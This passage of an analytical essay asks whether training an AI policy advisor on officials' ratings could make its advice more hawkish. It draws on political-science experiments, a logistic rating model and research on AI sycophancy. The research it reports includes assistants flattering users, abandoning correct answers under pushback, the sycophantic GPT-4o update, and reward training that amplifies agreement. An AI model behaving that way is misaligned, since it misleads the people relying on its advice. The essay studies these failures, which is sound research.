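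Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, studied the same community through more than 50 interviews and a survey of nearly 500 American foreign-policy and national-security professionals. About a quarter of survey respondents reported instances of professional pressure, and many participants perceived some "hawkflation" or groupthink. But the study also found a noticeable diversity of views on China, which is evidence against the idea that habit has made everyone a hawk. Cerny suggests, in a remark quoted by The Wire China, that confrontational language may make people seem more confrontational than they are. If so, officials might express milder opinions in private ratings, though habit could still make them prefer a tough tone.

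Selection could affect ratings without any pressure on individual officials. If tough-minded people are more likely to reach high office, the officials who rate memos may sincerely think Memo A is better. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) asked Israeli and American citizens to choose between invented parties or candidates. Security policy mattered as much to these choices as economic and religious policy, and far more than gender, race or experience.

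Voters who choose on security policy can elect doves as well as hawks. They also don't choose career officials, so the result bears only indirectly on most of the people who would use an AI advisor. Comparing officials' anonymous ratings with those of equally knowledgeable people outside government would provide better evidence. If officials were no more hawkish, selection would be unlikely to matter much. If they were more hawkish, keeping the ratings secret wouldn't change them, because officials would already be giving their honest opinion.

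### Choosing what the minister wants to hear

Many officials have to pass on the advice they receive. A staff officer who picks Memo B may have to defend it to a minister with a reputation for toughness, and can avoid the argument by picking Memo A. The economist Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993) analyses this kind of incentive. In its model, a firm pays a worker to investigate a question but can't check the answer against the truth. A manager has formed an opinion on the same question, so the firm judges the worker by how closely the report matches that opinion.

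This arrangement works well if the worker has no idea what the manager thinks. The worker's best guess at what a competent manager found is then the result of a careful investigation, so the worker does best by investigating carefully and reporting honestly. Once the worker has some idea of the manager's opinion, the worker does better by slanting the report towards it.

Suppose the staff officer estimates from their own evidence that a second warship has a 60% chance of causing a collision, and has heard that the minister puts the chance at 20% (both numbers are invented). The minister may know something the officer doesn't, so an honest officer might lower their estimate to 50%. An officer who wants a good appraisal will lower it further, towards 20%. The minister then hears their own opinion repeated and may take it for independent confirmation.

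In this model, even a worker who is not naturally a flatterer has a reason to flatter the manager, because the firm uses the manager's opinion to measure good work. The firm can get somewhat more honesty by tying pay less closely to that opinion, but the worker then has less reason to investigate carefully.

The theory predicts that officials' memo ratings will conform to what their superiors want, which needn't be hawkish advice. Staff whose minister wants calm would tend to favour Memo B. Ratings across a government would become more hawkish only if most ministers wanted tough advice, or if their staff believed they did. Ministers might want it partly because of the penalty for appearing weak. The theory applies much less to an official who reads the memo alone, doesn't have to pass it on and knows that no superior will see the rating.

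An advisor trained on these ratings is in a similar position to Prendergast's worker, since training rewards it for matching its raters' judgment. If the official is guessing what the minister wants, the advisor learns from that guess.

### A model of one rating

A small model helps to separate the official's judgment of the memos from the political pressure. Let *m* be Memo A's advantage over Memo B on the merits, as the official sees them. Let *w* be the weight the official gives to looking strong. The probability that the official picks Memo A is

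σ(*m* + *w*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when *m* + *w* is zero, so the official is equally likely to pick either memo, and it rises towards 100% as the sum grows. The randomness represents everything else that affects a click, such as fatigue or a badly written opening paragraph.

Suppose the official thinks Memo B is slightly better, so that *m* is −0.3. With no political pressure, the official picks Memo A 43% of the time. If *w* is 0.7, the sum becomes 0.4 and the official picks Memo A 60% of the time. The official now usually picks the memo they think is worse, though their opinion of the two memos hasn't changed. The table adds two other cases. The values are all illustrative, and nobody has measured *m* or *w* for serving officials.

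| Memo A's advantage on the merits (*m*) | Picks A if *w* = 0 | Picks A if *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (much worse) | 5% | 9% |
| −0.3 (slightly worse) | 43% | 60% |
| 0.4 (slightly better) | 60% | 75% |

Political pressure changes few choices when one memo is plainly better and the most when the memos are close in quality. Close calls are probably common, since a competent model rarely writes an obviously absurd memo. They also matter more than one would expect from the percentages, because training can magnify a 60% preference.

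The table shows the same figure, 60%, for two different officials. One thinks Memo B is better but wants to look strong, while the other thinks Memo A is better, so their ratings alone can't distinguish them. To recover *w*, a developer would have to change the pressure and keep the memos the same, for instance by telling half the officials that their minister will see the ratings. If 60% of that half picked Memo A and 43% of the others did, the difference would imply a *w* of about 0.7.

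That method would miss some of the political influence, because habit would still affect the secret ratings and the effects of selection would be part of *m*. The weight *w* might also be negative, for example for an official whose government depends on dovish voters and fears a belligerence cost.

### Experiments with legislators and officials

Several researchers have varied political pressure on real decision-makers while keeping the policy choice the same. They measured support for a policy or willingness to recommend it, rather than ratings of memos.

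In their other experiment, Tomz and colleagues described a crisis on the Lebanese border to current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. In the scenario, ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel to take hostages, and some had escaped back into Lebanon. The security establishment was divided over whether to attack their bases. Half the members read that more than 75% of voters wanted an attack and that citizens were demonstrating for it, and the other half read the reverse. Members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, by 16 percentage points according to *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025).

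The study's *Supplementary Information For “Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies”* reports that the researchers promised full anonymity, so no voter could have punished a member for an answer. Of the 288 people contacted, 87 replied, and about three-quarters of those had already left parliament, so many had no seat to lose. If former members responded to the poll as strongly as sitting ones, habit or respect for the voters would explain the result better than fear of punishment.

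Although the members answered privately, the experiment isn't equivalent to a private rating, because they were imagining a public decision, with demonstrators outside, and answered as if they had to make it. An official comparing two memos may not be imagining a public decision at all. The sample of 87 also leaves a wide margin of error around the 16 points.

In the experiment closest to the frigate case, Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia asked British MPs about military patrols in the South China Sea. Smetana and colleagues report that support for the patrols rose by 19 points when MPs learned that the public supported them. This is good evidence that opinion polls can affect legislators' views on a naval deployment in disputed waters. It doesn't show that MPs would think less of a well-argued memo against the patrols, and MPs need votes, unlike a defence ministry's staff.

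Unelected advisers respond in much the same way. According to Smetana and colleagues, Lin-Greenberg's *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises* (2022) found that US officers' support for an operation in Somalia was 15 points higher when the public supported it than when the public opposed it. Lin-Greenberg notes that unelected officials may have both institutional incentives and civic-minded reasons to recommend what is popular. An officer may believe that a democracy shouldn't fight wars its citizens reject.

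Smetana and colleagues asked directly about advice. They surveyed 103 British MPs and 420 US and 406 British government employees, asking them to imagine being their country's national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of people in a chemical attack on their country's military bases, after the president or prime minister had publicly threatened a nuclear response. Participants could advise a nuclear or a conventional strike. Some read that 81% of citizens supported nuclear retaliation, and others read that 81% opposed it.

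| Participants | Likely to advise a nuclear strike: public opposed | Public in favour | Expect the leader to prefer one: public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% | 48% | 67% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% | 37% | 59% |
| British MPs | 19% | 35% | 23% | 36% |

The effect on advice was clear in both groups of employees. It was similar in size among the MPs but fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), probably because there were so few MPs. On the scale used in the model above, the changes in advice are equivalent to raising *w* by roughly 0.7 to 0.9. These changes compare overwhelming public support with overwhelming opposition, so they are not estimates of *w* for memo ratings. Employees who saw no poll generally gave answers in between.

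The last two columns fit Prendergast's theory. The poll that made the employees more willing to advise a nuclear strike also made them think their leader was more likely to want one. Some may have changed their advice to suit the leader, while others may have changed their own view and assumed the leader would do the same. The experiment can't distinguish the two. Among MPs, the change in what they expected of the leader could easily be due to chance.

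The scenario also combines several political penalties that the frigate case separates. The leader had already threatened a nuclear response, so a conventional strike would break a public commitment and could bring an audience cost. The poll against nuclear use implied that a nuclear strike would bring a belligerence cost. An adviser who followed the polls could have been trying to avoid either penalty without fearing that the government would look weak.

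Public opinion also mattered less when the scenario involved a North Korean nuclear attack. In that scenario, the poll changed the share advising a nuclear strike by only 9 to 11 points, and the effect was statistically significant only among British employees. The weight people give to public opinion therefore depends on the crisis, so a single value of *w* is a simplification.

All these samples have limits. Smetana and colleagues recruited government employees in official policy roles through Prolific, a survey website, but few of them are likely to have advised a head of government. More importantly, in every experiment that included public opposition to force, participants supported force less when the public opposed it than when the public approved. The results are good evidence that officials follow public opinion, but they would imply a hawkish bias only if officials usually believed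 that the public wanted toughness.

Officials may instead underestimate public support for engagement abroad. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared seven surveys of 4,852 foreign-policy elites with matching surveys of 13,687 Americans between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist and inward-looking than it was. An official who shares this belief may expect voters to care little about a near-collision in distant waters, which would make *w* small. But voters can want fewer foreign commitments and still resent a government that lets a rival harass its ships, so the official may still fear looking weak.

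### Mistakes about the merits

An official who ignores politics can still misjudge the memos. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested how well 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners judge uncertainty. At four military education programmes, the officials estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about international affairs was true. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

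The officials were heavily overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 58% of the time. The officials did roughly as badly as 775 people recruited to take one of the same surveys. This result is a reason not to assume that officials will rate memos accurately just because they have a strong professional incentive to judge uncertainty well.

In the model, this kind of error affects *m*, the advantage the official perceives on the merits. It could favour Memo A, if the official overestimates the chance that a second warship will make the rival back off, or equally Memo B, if the official is too sure that talks will work. Officials did tend to overestimate the probability of whatever claim the researchers put to them. Some questions came in two versions that could not both be true, and the average probabilities for the two added up to 110%. That tendency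 might cancel out when an official compares two memos that each make an optimistic prediction.

An overconfident official may find a carefully hedged memo unconvincing and so reward a tough tone. This is an inference from Friedman's study, which measured neither hawkishness nor reactions to advice.

Some officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score (the squared error of their estimates, so lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, better than either group. The reading helped almost entirely by making officials more cautious. This suggests that a short warning can change how officials judge probabilities, but it wouldn't remove an incentive to look strong.

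### Political cost as part of the merits

A minister might object that *w* isn't a distortion. A government that loses its majority over the frigate can't carry out Memo B or anything else. In a democracy, voters are entitled to some influence over foreign policy, and a minister who ignores them isn't necessarily a better strategist. On this view, advice that ignores the government's survival is bad advice, and political damage belongs in *m* with everything else.

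There is evidence that politicians see it this way. The Knesset members believed that defying public opinion over war would do a government serious political damage. Tomz and colleagues asked them whether such a government would lose seats or fall, and whether it would struggle to win support for its other policies. A government that struggled to win support could be less able to manage the next incident at sea. Smetana and colleagues acknowledge that their results would look the same whether officials wanted political rewards or sincerely meant to represent the public.

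The objection holds for part of *w*. If parliament won't fund six months of patrols, a memo that recommends them has a real flaw. It is much harder to defend marking down Memo B because the minister might sneer at it or because the official's name is on the rating.

One reply is to have officials give each memo two separate scores, one for its likely effect on the dispute with the rival and one for whether the government could keep enough support at home. Political advice would still be available, because the minister could see both scores and decide how much the second should count.

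Separate scores also reduce the risk of counting the same political penalty for looking weak twice. Suppose an advisor trained on officials' ratings has learned to add 0.7 to its assessment of Memo A because the memo looks strong. The minister mistakes this for a strategic judgment and adds another 0.7 for the politics. With *m* at −0.3, the total is 1.1, and the minister picks Memo A 75% of the time, instead of the 60% that would result from counting the 0.7 once. The advisor might also keep adding the 0.7 under a new government that doesn't fear looking weak.

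Keeping the two assessments apart is hard. Fissell (2026), writing about civilian control of the US military, argues that telling senior officers to be "apolitical" gives them little guidance, because nearly every issue they face involves political judgment, even how to use scarce resources. Sending a second warship to one place means taking it from another, and that decision reflects a view of which commitments matter most. Fissell finds it more promising to distinguish advising from advocacy. An AI advisor could apply this distinction by setting out the domestic consequences of each memo without pressing the minister to choose one.

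Public opinion can also change what a policy achieves abroad. In another of Smetana and colleagues' scenarios, Pakistan had used nuclear weapons against Indian forces and India was considering its response. When the Indian public opposed nuclear retaliation, 61% of US government employees thought India was likely to carry it out, compared with 82% when the public favoured it. A rival navy might take a second warship more seriously if it knew that voters supported the deployment. A strategic assessment that left out public opinion would then be wrong.

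The two scores therefore have to separate consequences rather than facts. Public support for the patrol belongs in the strategic score to the extent that it affects what the rival does, and in the political score to the extent that it affects the government's standing. The experiments on public opinion don't show whether officials can keep to this rule, because participants reported what they would support or advise overall.

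A researcher could test whether the penalty carries over by using a poll that the rival can't see. All the officials would read the same two memos. Half would learn from a confidential government survey that most voters wanted a forceful response, and the other half would learn that most wanted talks. Both groups would then estimate how the rival's navy would react to each memo over the next week. The poll shouldn't change those estimates, since the rival doesn't know about it and a week is too short for support at home to run out. If officials who were told that voters wanted force expected better results from Memo A than the other group did, the political penalty would be affecting their strategic scores. Separate scoring would then be worse than none, because the minister would trust a number that only appeared to be free of politics.

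## What raters have been found to reward in preference training

That test would require a ministry's cooperation. Researchers have had easier access to crowdworkers and ordinary chatbot users, who have compared many thousands of pairs of answers for AI developers. Few of those answers resembled the frigate memos, but the raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user and to dislike answers that hedged. Either tendency could affect the choice between Memo A and Memo B.

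### Agreement with the user

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues tested whether language models repeat their users' views back to them. They opened each question with a short biography, for example of a 38-year-old doctoral student in computer science, and checked whether the model's answer moved towards that person's views. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) write in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that Perez's group presented sycophancy as a systematic bias that comes from training on human approval.

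Batzner and colleagues object that none of the sycophancy studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. They add that tests with invented biographies may mistake personalisation for sycophancy. For example, such a test could wrongly count an advisor as sycophantic for giving a naval officer more detail about ships than it gives a diplomat.

Perez's test measured models, so it couldn't show what raters had rewarded. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, went to the ratings themselves. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was less assertive and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula for the crowdworkers' choices:

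P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer 1 has more of a feature, −1 if answer 2 has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight raters give that feature. This is the same kind of model as σ(*m* + *w*) for the official's click, but with 23 terms instead of two. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

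Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Crowdworkers also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user and was otherwise equal would win at most about 56% of the time. In the earlier model, that corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, a third of the 0.7 used there for illustration. The true weight could be somewhat larger, because the statistical method assumes that effects are close to zero.

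The five trained assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested were far more sycophantic than this slight preference would suggest. When users said "I don't think that's right", one early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Either training had magnified a small preference, which is mathematically possible, or the sycophancy came partly from another source.

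### Confident and hedged wording

Officials may also respond to how a memo sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes from raters. The researchers had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some hidden instructions asked the models to answer "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", some asked them to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and some didn't mention tone. Crowdworkers, who were allowed to look facts up, then marked the errors. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

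| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers saw a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though those answers contained the most. The figures are rough, since the researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction and knew what they were looking for. The cautious answers were shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Even so, the crowdworkers missed about nine in ten of the errors in assertive answers and fewer than half of those in cautious ones.

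A separate group of crowdworkers scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. These scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although people may also describe an answer as assertive because they think it is good. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, wrote more assertively than a Cohere model with the same quality scores, but the two models differ in many other ways.

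Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of uncertainty ("maybe") and certainty ("I'm certain") in four preference datasets. Uncertain phrases appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters had rejected and 4.47% of those they had chosen. In head-to-head comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Emphatic answers did slightly worse than plain ones, so raters were penalising doubt without rewarding extra certainty.

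An open-source reward model trained on these datasets had the same tendency. Zhou and colleagues had it score the openings of possible answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings were fragments such as "I think it's", with no city named, so the results don't show how much a few hedges would lower the score of a finished memo.

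The raters may have had a good reason to dislike hedges. When the same researchers asked nine models to answer exam questions and express their confidence, 53% of the answers worded with certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those worded with uncertainty. A rater who marks down hedged answers will therefore often be marking down worse ones. The comparison of phrases in the preference datasets didn't control for this difference in accuracy.

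Another of their experiments helps explain why plain answers did so well. In a trivia game, 25 participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was emphatic or plain, but looked the answer up about 90% of the time after a hedge. People apparently read an unqualified statement as a confident one. This would also reconcile the two studies, because an assertive answer in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues needn't have contained a phrase like "I'm certain".

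Deleting "might" and "on balance" from a frigate memo would probably raise its rating more than adding "without any doubt", so raters would favour whichever memo hedges less. If restrained memos hedge more, perhaps because the success of talks depends on the rival's reply, then raters who dislike hedging would make recommendations more hawkish even if they had no view on policy. But the result of sending a second warship is also uncertain, and an honest Memo A would need as many qualifications as Memo B. Neither study measured whether hedging varies with the policy an answer recommends.

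Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Readers' reactions to confident prose have probably changed less.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These experiments used paid raters. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o involved ordinary users rating their own conversations, which is closer to an official rating a memo. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

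The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

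OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the ordinary ways OpenAI teaches its models. The two accounts suggest that how heavily OpenAI weighted users' approval mattered more than whether it used their approval at all.

OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because the users had liked it. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well when it is judged by whether users like it. An agency that trained an advisor on officials' ratings and then tested it by surveying the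 same officials could make the same mistake.

Outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's explanation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted at the end of July that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The case is good evidence that a developer can accidentally give users' approval too much influence, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

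### When agreement is a mistake

Because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built an automated grader that first classifies the user's claim as valid, contested, invalid or something else. It then scores the answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. In a check on 299 examples, the grader agreed with the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

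The researchers applied it to three public datasets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had asked the question themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public chose between answers, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study diverse values, annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time.

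| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena result independently confirms Sharma and colleagues' finding, but the HH-RLHF result doesn't, because they analysed the same dataset.

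The averages hide large differences between kinds of claim. The next table gives the same gap, in percentage points, for four of them.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

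When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the answer that agreed with it, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the one that challenged it. A general human preference for flattery can't explain both results.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rating procedures put people in different roles. Someone voting on an open website may pick the answer they like, while an annotator in a study of values may think harder about which answer is right. This is plausible but untested, because the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and raters. If they are right, an official rating a reply to their own question would be most like a Chatbot Arena voter, while a retired officer paid by a developer to compare memos would be closer to an HH-RLHF crowdworker.

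Raters in all three datasets leaned towards responses that agreed with the user on contested claims, especially when the user seemed closed to disagreement. An official who types that the government's last responses were too soft is usually making such a claim. The evidence is mixed on whether raters are more careful with serious subjects. In HH-RLHF the gap was smaller on high-stakes questions than on low-stakes ones (2.9 points versus 12.5), but in Chatbot Arena it was larger (16.3 versus 7.8).

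### Instructions to automated judges, and user profiles

The same researchers also tested language models as judges. They chose 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote grading instructions for each value. The researchers did not mention sycophancy in their request, but for social harmony Claude Opus instructed the judge to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

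For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under a judge that emphasised that value and another under a judge that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained towards the values inappropriately agreed with users 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained towards the opposites, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. Training under a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.89%, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.34 points at step 10 and was still growing when training ended.

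All 20 values had an effect in the same direction, but the researchers had picked them to do so. When they tried 20 values chosen at random, the effects were in both directions. The experiment is therefore evidence that a judge's instructions can distort a model without anyone intending it, but not good evidence of how often that happens. A developer who told a judge to favor "decisive" advice would have reason to check whether the judge had started to favor escalation.

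The largest effect in the study involved no training. The researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question designed to tempt them into agreeing. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question.

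A stored note about an official's views could therefore make an advisor more agreeable even before any ratings are collected. The users in this experiment were synthetic and the questions were designed to elicit agreement, so the 7-point difference measures how sensitive the models are to profiles, not how often a deployed assistant agrees with its users when it shouldn't.

### Sycophancy before preference training

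If raters' preferences cause sycophancy, a model should become more sycophantic during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. The study measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, sided with the user's stated opinions, or flattered the user when giving personal advice. The table shows these rates after each model had learned to imitate example answers and after preference training.

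| Behaviour | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Siding with the user's opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flattery in personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of the four involved OLMo 3. Most of the behaviour was already present in the base models, which sided with the user's opinions 71% to 72% of the time. A model unaffected by those opinions would have done so half the time.

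This is the best evidence against blaming raters, and it helps explain how the assistants Sharma and colleagues tested could be so much more sycophantic than the crowdworkers' choices implied. But the evidence is limited. SmolLM3 already sided with users on 91.8% of opinion questions before preference training, so there was little room for an increase. All three developers also used methods that adjust the model directly from stored pairs, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning for GPT-4o.

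Raters may also have influenced the earlier stage indirectly. Larger commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote many of the example answers that these models imitated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

They also looked for sycophancy inside the networks, by finding a pattern of activity that distinguishes answers agreeing with the user from answers that don't. In the preference data for all three models, the chosen answers showed more of this pattern than the rejected ones, so the choices favoured sycophancy even where the trained model's behaviour didn't get worse. But the imitation data were about as sycophantic on average, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples.

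Removing human preferences from the reward wouldn't necessarily help either. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in the final training stage, which came after preference training and rewarded answers a computer could check.

The same caution applies to hawkish advice. If an advisor recommends pressure in 60 memos out of 100, its developer can't attribute this to officials' ratings without knowing how often the advisor recommended pressure before it was trained on them. A developer can easily make this comparison if it keeps a copy of the model from each stage of training, but an agency that buys only the finished product can't.

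### What carries over to officials

None of these studies used officials as raters, and none measured whether raters prefer hawkish recommendations. The dislike of hedging seems the most likely to apply to officials too, because it appeared across different tasks and seems to come from how people ordinarily read. But officials who work with intelligence assessments see words such as "probably" every day and may mind them less than crowdworkers do.

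Whether officials would share the preference for agreement is harder to predict. The preference appears in some datasets, is almost absent in another, and reverses on some kinds of claim. Results from one group of raters under one set of instructions are a poor guide to another group's behaviour, so an agency would have to measure its own officials' preferences under the procedure it meant to use.

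These studies provide almost no evidence about the penalty for appearing weak. A crowdworker comparing two recipes does not answer to a minister or a parliamentary committee. Political pressure changed the recommendations that legislators and officials made, but nobody yet knows how strongly it would affect the ratings they give.

The method that Sharma and colleagues used could at least measure a preference for hawkish advice if researchers added a feature recording which of the two answers is more hawkish. The formula would also include assertiveness and agreement with the user, so it could separate that preference from a liking for tough tone or flattery. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 550 mixed pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 56 to 44 preference, and more than 3,000 to detect one as small as Community Alignment's 52 to 48. Both numbers would rise if a few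 officials supplied most of the ratings, because one person's choices tend to be similar.

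## How a small preference for hawkish answers grows in training

Crowdworkers only slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user, but the assistants Sharma and colleagues tested were far more sycophantic than that preference would suggest. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training magnifies a preference this way. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference training that uses a reward model.

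### The amplification theorem

Preference training aims for a high average reward, minus a penalty for straying from the base policy. If an algorithm solved this problem perfectly, the probability of each answer *y* would become

π(*y*) = π_base(*y*) · e^(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*.

Here π_base(*y*) is the answer's probability before preference training, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and β is the optimisation pressure. *Z* is the average of e^(β*r*) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Training therefore reweights answers that the model could already give. If β is zero, every answer has a weight of 1 and nothing changes. As β grows, more of the probability moves to the answers with the highest rewards. (Some papers use β for the strength of the penalty, so a large β there means weak optimisation.)

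Now let *g*(*y*) measure some behaviour. For example, it could be 1 if a memo is hawkish and 0 if it is restrained, so that its average is the share of hawkish memos. The theorem states that

average of *g* after training − average of *g* before training = Cov(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*.

The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers that show more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights. *Z* is always positive, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with e^(β*r*) among the base policy's answers. This can happen even if the raters don't care about the behaviour. If an advisor's hawkish memos were better written, raters who cared only about good prose would still make its advice more hawkish.

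The theorem covers any behaviour that can be scored on a bounded scale. Shapira and colleagues use it to study agreement with users' false beliefs and don't discuss hawkish advice. Applying it to the frigate memos extends their work, and the memo figures below are invented for illustration.

### From a 60% preference to 76% of memos

Suppose that before preference training, an advisor recommends pressure in 30 of every 100 memos about the frigate. Its raters think the restrained memos are slightly better, but they want to look strong. So when they compare a hawkish memo with a restrained one, they pick the hawkish one 60% of the time, as in the earlier model of an official's rating.

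A reward model usually treats the probability that one answer beats another as σ(difference in reward), where σ is the logistic function. A 60% preference for hawkish answers then implies a difference equal to the log-odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The reward gap is the average reward of hawkish answers minus that of restrained ones. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that all hawkish answers have the same reward and all restrained answers have the same reward, so the gap is about 0.4 in every pair with one of each.

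Only differences in reward matter, so we can set the reward of restrained memos to 0 and that of hawkish memos to 0.4. Each restrained memo then has a weight of e^0 = 1. At β = 1, each hawkish memo has a weight of e^0.4 = 1.49, and the new hawkish share is

(30 × 1.49) / (30 × 1.49 + 70 × 1) = 44.8 / 114.8 = 39%.

At β = 5, each hawkish memo has a weight of e^2 = 7.39, and the share becomes

(30 × 7.39) / (30 × 7.39 + 70 × 1) = 221.7 / 291.7 = 76%.

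The advisor now gives hawkish advice more often than the officials chose it. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a hawkish memo by the odds that raters prefer it, about 3 to 2. The formula in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the same 39% by multiplying each answer's original probability by the raters' preference for it. At β = 5, training applies this multiplication five times.

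If the officials did not care about looking strong, their log-odds would be −0.3. At β = 5, each hawkish memo would have a weight of e^(−1.5) = 0.22, and the hawkish share would fall to 9%. The table also includes a case in which the officials care a little about looking strong, but not enough to prefer the hawkish memos.

| Weight on looking strong (*w*) | Reward gap | Hawkish memos at β = 1 | Hawkish memos at β = 5 |
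|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 24% | 9% |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 28% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 39% | 76% |

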